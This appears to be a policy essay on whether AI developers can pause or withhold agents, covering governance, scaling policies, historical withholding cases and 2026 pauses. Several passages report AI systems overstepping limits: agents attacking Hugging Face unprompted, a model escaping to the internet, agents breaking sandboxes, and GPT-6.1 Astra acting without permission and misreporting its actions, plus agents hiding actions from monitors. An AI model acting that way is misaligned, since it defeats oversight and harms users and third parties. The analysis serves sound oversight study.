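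### Who controls Anthropic

In an ordinary listed company, shareholders who dislike restraint can vote out the directors. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against this with a special class of share that, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, lets them run the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The trust takes control only after enough founders have left. Outside investors can still sell their shares, which would reduce how much Anthropic raises in its next share sale. Google and Amazon have more influence because they own shares, supply computing power and resell Anthropic's models.

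The founders could therefore choose restraint against their investors' wishes, but outsiders couldn't easily force them to, and the prospectus suggests that they don't intend to show much restraint alone. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also reads the company's central plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company with that plan might withhold agents from customers but would find it very hard to withhold them from its own researchers.

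### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main written commitment to hold back is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In September 2023, the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February 2026.

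The company's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, whose definitions of tools and agents began this debate, led work on the new version.

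Many accounts of the change describe a pause that now depends on having a significant lead. The wording in the policy's appendix is close to that but more complicated. Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only if:

- it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one;
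- it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".

The delay then lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy gives no number of months, and Anthropic judges whether it has the lead. According to Anthropic's own August figures, AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, so this clause had probably not taken effect by then.

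The clause allows a company to go ahead when it is in doubt about its rivals. The commitment applies only if the company has clear evidence about their unreleased models, which it can seldom get. It may never apply, because the leading company is usually only weeks ahead.

Anthropic could also have to delay if it were in second place. It promises that if every competitor that has highly capable models, or is close to having them, can make strong arguments that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay until it can. This clause would apply only after everyone else had become careful, when waiting would hurt Anthropic least.

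Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, out by July, keeps the lead clause and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That wording allowed for the six-week delay but did not commit the company to a pause.

The weaker commitment may still be more useful than the old one, because rivals and regulators gain nothing from a promise a company drops when it becomes hard to keep. The policy also lets outsiders see the company's reasoning. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to riskier competitors, it must publish what it knows about them, and both its board and the trust must approve. In other cases, the chief executive and one other officer decide. The board can rewrite the whole policy after consulting the trust.

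### Amodei's call for a slower pace

A company that would lose too much by slowing down alone can try to slow its competitors as well. Amodei (2026) tried this in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind about the speed of progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

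Amodei did not propose to stop training. He wanted developers to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and to use it to make them safer. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
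3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check on the other.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to delay their products, so a company may find it easier to persuade competitors than to bargain with them.

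Other company heads responded quickly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Agents would then still be working inside the laboratories, where they do the most to lengthen a lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

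OpenAI's reply is some evidence that a leader's example can change what its rivals do. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up sales, and even that promise has proved hard to keep in full. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies have let evaluators in but not shown them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

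In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leader gains from a rule that freezes everyone's position, which is a good reason to let someone else write the rule, even if the rule itself is sound.

Amodei (2026) moved partway towards this view in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for legislation and admitted that Anthropic's strategy contains a tension. A leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

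In the same essay, Amodei calls for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and would let a regulator extend the wait. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait only 14 days on its own. Rivals that wait less can use the extra time to compete against it, and only a law that binds them too would remove that danger.

### What a government can do that a company can't

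A government can fund AI research with taxes, without selling anything. The Manhattan Project had no customers, and the officials who ran it worried about a congressional investigation, not bankruptcy. A government can also license or forbid agents at home. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese summary, explains that the legislation Amodei proposed would let the authorities block a dangerous model's release, and even its training and internal use. If the United States used such powers on all its developers at once, none of them would lose customers to another American company, and the lead that mattered would be nine months instead of a few weeks.

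Governments can also slow their rivals. Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with measures against theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Under the earlier formula for how long a lead lasts, a nine-month lead that shrinks by half a month every month disappears in 18 months. If chip restrictions cut the shrinkage to 0.3 months per month, the lead lasts 30 months. A company can hide its methods, but it has no comparable way to slow a foreign competitor.

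A government can do without sales only if it does the research itself. In the United States, private companies do most of it, and a large part of the public invests in them. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market and a record one-third of American wealth depended on the AI boom. If a ban on agents cut the value of those shares by a quarter, the whole market would fall by 10% even if no other shares fell, and the president who imposed the ban would have to explain the loss to voters.

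More people can overrule a government than can overrule Anthropic's founders. Courts can strike down a ban, and the next Congress can repeal it. The armed services may also resist, as the Pentagon did when it cut Anthropic out of military contracts over limits on the use of its models. Export controls cover some chips and equipment made by allies, so they work only as long as those allies cooperate. But elections can also bring restraint. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions on AI as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. A government's commitment in either direction may last only until the next election, unless a law or treaty makes it harder to reverse.

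### A lead as a reason to keep going

President Trump has treated the American lead in AI as a reason to keep going, whereas the argument for restraint depends on a leader far enough ahead feeling able to slow down. In late September 2026 he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said others wanted to stop American progress because "we're leading China by a lot", and added, "we're going to keep it that way" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*).

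Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned earlier that month about falling behind. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", he said, according to Axios, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Bessent treated the American lead as one the country could lose, while Trump treated it as large, but both concluded that the United States should not slow down. A longer lead would therefore not necessarily have changed the policy.

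By the earlier formula, if a nine-month lead shrinks by half a month every month, a government content to keep three months of it could hold back for a year. A government that wants to keep its whole lead can't hold back at all, even if it is three years ahead. Trump's remark describes a government that wants to keep its whole lead. But it is one remark to reporters, made by a president who also thinks that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, and he might judge differently after a serious accident. Still, anyone assessing a state's claim that it can wait should ask how much of its lead the state is willing to lose.

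Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to keep advanced AI under American control. A leader that asks for a slower pace while restricting its rival's access to chips gives the rival a reason to suspect its motives, even if each measure makes sense on its own.

### One project instead of several

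If competition between developers is the problem, governments could merge them. Under the proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), one international laboratory would have the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI, and member states would ban such work everywhere else. The laboratory would have no rivals, so it would not have to deploy agents to keep up.

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, the research organisation Forethought tentatively advised against merging Western AI companies into a single national project. A merger would end the race between the companies, but it might make the race with China fiercer. It would also concentrate a great deal of power, which Forethought considered the strongest objection.

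In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour a halt over a joint project because they doubt that anyone, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

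Their proposed agreement, led by those two countries, would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips where inspectors could monitor them. Existing AI would remain in use. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

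The table compares the three kinds of leader on the four points. The entries for a joint project are judgements, because no such project exists.

| | Company (Anthropic) | Government (United States) | Joint international project |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it pays for computing power | Sales, mostly of recent models, and new shares | Taxes and borrowing, but the companies it would restrain need sales | Contributions from members |
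| Who can overrule its leadership | Its founders control it; investors can only sell | Voters, Congress and courts | Its most powerful members |
| What it can do to rivals | Set an example, protect its methods, lobby for laws | License or ban agents at home and restrict chips abroad | Ban rival projects in member states |
| How long its commitments last | 29 months for its original promise | Often until the next election | Until a major member leaves |

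The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, rejects the idea that democracies should race to build AGI first and then use their lead to keep the peace. He calls this a suicide race. If nobody can control the result, it makes no difference who builds it. He would have each country ban systems whose makers can't show, with numbers, that they are controllable, much as regulators require of aircraft and medicines. The great powers would then develop ever stronger tools while nuclear deterrence kept them from attacking each other. (By "tools" Tegmark means any AI that people can reliably control, which could include agents.)

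People who fear a permanent dictatorship more than a loss of control find this unconvincing. Suppose, for illustration, that without a race people have an 80% chance of keeping control of AI, and the democracies have a 50% chance of getting there first. The democracies want both, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If racing raises their chance of being first to 90% but lowers the chance of control to 40%, the chance of both falls to 36%, and they should not race. If the chance of control falls only to 60%, the chance of both rises to 54%, and racing looks better. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much haste endangers control, and having a long lead does not settle that.

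### The cost of having no equal

A company or state with a lead long enough to make restraint easy also risks creating the concentration of power that Stix and colleagues feared from internal deployment. A state with no equal could use its agents against other states or its own citizens. Scher and colleagues, who want to stop the race, concede that their agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more.

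This danger belongs in the calculation alongside the danger of haste. With invented figures:

| Lead | Chance of a catastrophe from haste | Chance that the leader seriously abuses its power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 9 months | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 36 months | 1% | 9% | 10% |

On these numbers, the middle lead is the safest, although the longest makes restraint easiest. If outside checks halved the chance of abuse, the totals would become 10.5%, 6% and 5.5%, making the longest lead the safest. Such checks would have to bind the people in charge. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers have controls that prevent even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on its use. This recommendation is for the whole industry, however, and the company does not promise to meet it unilaterally.

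## How long developers have held back, and signs that restraint is ending

By the rough rule given earlier, a company three weeks ahead of determined rivals could do without agents for about six weeks, and a country nine months ahead could do without them for a year and a half. In practice, leaders have held things back for anywhere from 11 days to more than a decade, and the size of their technical lead explains surprisingly little of the difference.

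### AT&T's answering machine

In the 1930s AT&T ran most of the American telephone network. In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at its research arm, Bell Laboratories, had a working machine that answered calls and recorded messages magnetically. AT&T kept it off the market. The historian Mark Clark, working from company archives some sixty years later, found that managers feared people would use the telephone less if they knew conversations could be recorded. Businesses, for example, might stop negotiating by telephone if the other side could produce a recording afterwards.

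AT&T's technical lead was small. The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen patented magnetic recording in the 1890s, and the German company AEG showed a good tape recorder in 1935. But AT&T forbade its customers to attach anyone else's equipment to its lines, so a rival with a better recorder couldn't connect it to an American telephone. In 1947 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated the network, allowed customers to connect recorders that sounded a regular warning beep. The commission didn't strike down the general ban on other companies' equipment until 1968.

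AT&T therefore held back for at least 13 years to protect its existing business, much as Arrow's replacement effect would predict. No AI company has that kind of protection from competitors, because they don't need the leader's permission to sell an agent.

### GPT-2 and Google's chatbots

GPT-2 was an early language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model had also become less useful by then, because two graduate students at Brown University had published their own version on 22 August, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement.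 Their version took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Google held back for much longer with a shorter lead. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena but did not release it. In 2021 it announced a successor, LaMDA, which a limited number of outsiders could try from August 2022. Executives worried that false or offensive answers would damage the company's reputation. In April 2020 Facebook released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, and reported that people preferred it to Meena. Facebook was judging its own product, but if it was right, Google held back for three years even though its technical lead lasted three months.

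Google could hold back because BlenderBot took no business from it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, looked as if it might replace some web searches. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and began letting the public use it 43 days later.

Google had finished LaMDA but held it back, so Bard is also a test of how quickly a leader can release a product when a rival moves first. Google opened Bard to the public 111 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The earlier estimate that a company using agents internally could offer them to customers within weeks may therefore be optimistic for a large company that hasn't prepared.

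### Releases to selected customers

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. Outsiders couldn't measure its lead. The limited phase lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 more widely on 9 June. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026), Anthropic had gone through a voluntary government review and added guardrails in response.

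A few days later the government directed Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* mentions reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the authorities that users could get around the safeguards. By 26 June Anthropic had permission to give Mythos 5 to a select group again.

On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* explains that the government approved the customers in advance, using unpublished criteria. OpenAI objected to this process becoming "the long-term default". CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* describes GPT-5.6 Sol as available to the public on 1 September, so the limit lasted less than ten weeks.

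The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limit on GPT-5.6 show that a government can stop a release within days, which a company's rivals cannot do. Neither was voluntary restraint by a leading developer.

### Pauses in training

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and postponed its largest planned training run. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that smaller training runs and tests would continue, partly to gather evidence that the large run would be safe. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

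OpenAI also stopped much of the work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In early August it had concluded that the model might be able to break into well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Its own rules required stronger safeguards at that level, which it calls "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported that the company began releasing the model two days later. The suspension can't have lasted much more than four weeks.

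The new safeguards may have slowed OpenAI more than the pause did. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI was developing a monitor to alert people within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and that the monitor would need 20% more computing power. By the Institute for Progress's rule, doubling computing power is worth a little over three months of progress, so a 20% difference is worth about 26 days, nearly twice the length of the two-week pause.

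Anthropic made a similar decision that summer after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It stopped outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report, adds that Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet. In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, the longest training delay either company has disclosed.

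OpenAI's next halt is the closest any leading developer has come to giving up agents. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped running them with access to other programs, even inside the company. Staff could presumably still ask those models questions, so OpenAI briefly used its agents only as tools.

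The Tribune reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before restarting. It is less clear how well the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In work earlier in the year, the two organisations found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

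OpenAI kept launching products during the halt. According to its list of releases, it introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, so its customers may not have noticed any restraint. OpenAI announced the halt five days after it began and the restart 22 days after it happened, so anyone relying on those announcements would have thought the halt lasted four weeks.

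The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI later said the halt had hurt it competitively, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. OpenAI did not quantify the harm. The halt can't have shortened its lead by more than 11 days, though a close rival can overtake in that time. The company told the Los Angeles Times and other outlets that it expects to "hit pause" again.

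### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models still inside

On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model sometimes acted without the user's permission and was not always honest about what it had done. The model that had reached the internet a week earlier was a different one.

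Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the user's instructions and "avoiding laziness", which means continuing to try after meeting an obstacle. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. If more persistent models also tend to overstep their instructions, a developer that trains for better agents will face this problem repeatedly.

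OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it gave up little by shelving it. It was still selling GPT-6 Astra, and a day after the decision it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the release of the next Astra model to 17 November, 50 days after the decision. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

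Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models than those they have released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some thought the companies should keep future models internal, and others thought training should stop. Neither company has adopted either policy, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 the week before Mills's article. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

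OpenAI has published one measurement that includes its next internal model. It is the logarithm of *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. This logarithm is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower score is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce important results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the published graph as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

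Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none of them will go beyond until they can monitor models better. He expects surprising new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Restraint would be much easier to measure under such a limit than under a promise to be careful. But he acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after a model's initial training. Much of a model's skill as an agent comes from that later training, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build better agents.

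### What the cases have in common

The leads in this table for 2026 are judgements based on the measurements described earlier, except where an outsider could not measure them.

| What the developer held back | Lead at the time | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T: answering machine, 1934 | Secure, through control of the network | At least 13 years | A regulator's order |
| OpenAI: full GPT-2, February 2019 | About 6 months | Almost 9 months | Little sign of misuse, and other people's copies |
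| Google: Meena and LaMDA, from January 2020 | About 3 months | 3 years | ChatGPT's success |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unmeasured | About 2 months | Wider release of Fable 5 with guardrails |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None clear | Under 10 weeks | Wider release after a limit set by the government |
| OpenAI: training for release, summer 2026 | Weeks at most | 2 weeks | Better security and monitoring |
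| OpenAI: much work on GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Weeks at most | About 4 weeks | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic: some riskier training, summer 2026 | Weeks at most | Several weeks | The company's own decision |
| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models, September 2026 | Weeks at most | 11 days | Repairs to its security |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | About level with Anthropic | 50 days until its successor | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra |
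| Anthropic: training of its next model, autumn 2026 | A few months at most | At least 6 weeks | The company's own decision |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: strongest internal models | A few months at most | Unreleased in late November 2026 | Nothing yet |

The completed cases from 2026 lasted between 11 days and about ten weeks, which is close to the six weeks that the rule allows a company with a three-week lead. But they are a weak test of the rule, because in most of them the company resumed when it judged its safeguards good enough, and no company said that its lead had run out. The cases also come from two companies in the same few months, responding to some of the same incidents.

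Google's three years of holding back don't fit the rule well. Its technical lead had gone by April 2020, so by that rule it should have been under pressure long before ChatGPT. But nobody was threatening its search business. A company seems to come under pressure when a rival's product starts to attract its customers, which can happen years after the rival has caught up technically. An AI company that earns nearly all its money from its newest models will face that pressure much sooner.

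The two longest cases also had little to do with public safety. AT&T was protecting its revenue and Google its reputation. GPT-2, at almost nine months, was the longest case in which a developer held back mainly because it feared what others might do with a model or what the model might do itself.

Only some of these cases concern agents as such. GPT-2, Meena and LaMDA only produced text. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview mainly because of what it could do to software. OpenAI's two-week pause, its September halt, Anthropic's summer pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra were responses to systems acting without permission, but both companies kept selling other agents. No leading developer has sold only advisory AI while its competitors sold agents, so we can't tell from these cases how long one would last.

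Developers may also have held back quietly more often than the record shows. Hickman's machine was largely forgotten until Clark found the papers, and a laboratory that decides against training a model has no reason to tell its rivals. Some apparent restraint has other causes. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) attributes this to a shortage of computing power. Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary safety pause with his staff at about the same time, so an outsider might have mistaken the limit on subscriptions for caution.

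### Signs that restraint is eroding

Most of the 2026 cases ended with an announcement. A longer commitment to do without agents could end gradually, through small, unannounced changes. The table lists each sign with something an outsider could count or ask the company to count.

| Sign | What to measure | A reading so far |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions for internal use | Agents' workdays for each researcher's workday | 3.1 at OpenAI in mid-August 2026 |
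| Approvals become automatic | Share of requests accepted, and share of planted bad requests refused | Users of Claude Code accept 93%; the second figure is unknown |
| Products called tools act for longer | Longest stretch of work without human input | From under 25 minutes to over 45 in Claude Code, October 2025 to January 2026 |
| A smaller model replaces the one held back | Difference in scores, and days between the two decisions | One day between shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and launching GPT-6.1 Sol |
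| Selected customers become ordinary customers | Number of customers with access, and who can refuse them | Not published |
| A rival's launch | Days until the leader changes its plans | 68 at Google in 2022–23 |
| A funding round | Computing bills already promised, as a share of revenue | About 55% for Anthropic's largest contract, by the earlier estimate |
| A government order | Days until it expires, and who can waive it | The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release |

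These measurements are more useful when tracked over time than when taken once. When a leading company promises to hold back, an assessor could record each figure and agree with the company on a value that would break the promise. For example, if the longest stretch of unsupervised work was five minutes at the start and the agreed limit was ten, a rise to 40 minutes would break the promise, and nobody would have to argue about whether the product was still a tool.

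Reviewers may accept most requests because they have stopped checking, or because most requests are harmless. An assessor can test which is true by planting 20 clearly harmful requests among the ordinary ones. Reviewers who approve 93% of everything at random would refuse one or two of the 20. If they refuse 18, they are still reading what they approve, even if their overall acceptance rate stays above 90%.

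Internal exceptions deserve the most attention because customers can't see them. The August pause exempted smaller training runs, while the September halt covered even the company's own use of its best models. An assessor should ask for the list of exemptions at the start and again each month. OpenAI's promise to keep publishing its perplexity scores could help, since a growing gap between its best internal and best released models would suggest that the company had moved its agents to internal use.

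A developer can widen access for selected customers without changing its official policy. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) reports that in early December OpenAI and Amazon offered companies GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws, along with up to $25 million in credits for eligible customers. There may be good defensive reasons for this, but a developer that subsidizes customers' use of a model is no longer trying to keep that use small.

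Outside events give earlier warning than the company's own figures, but they also produce false alarms. Anthropic announced its six-week delay in the same month that it sold shares to the public, so raising money doesn't always end restraint. The computing contracts that follow a share sale may matter more, because the company must pay for them whether or not it sells agents.

Government orders can delay the use of new models or speed it up. In June 2026 the US government made two companies hold back models they wanted to sell, while the Pentagon was demanding faster adoption of new models for its own use. If a leading developer is waiting only because of an order, the order's expiry date is the best estimate of when it will stop waiting.
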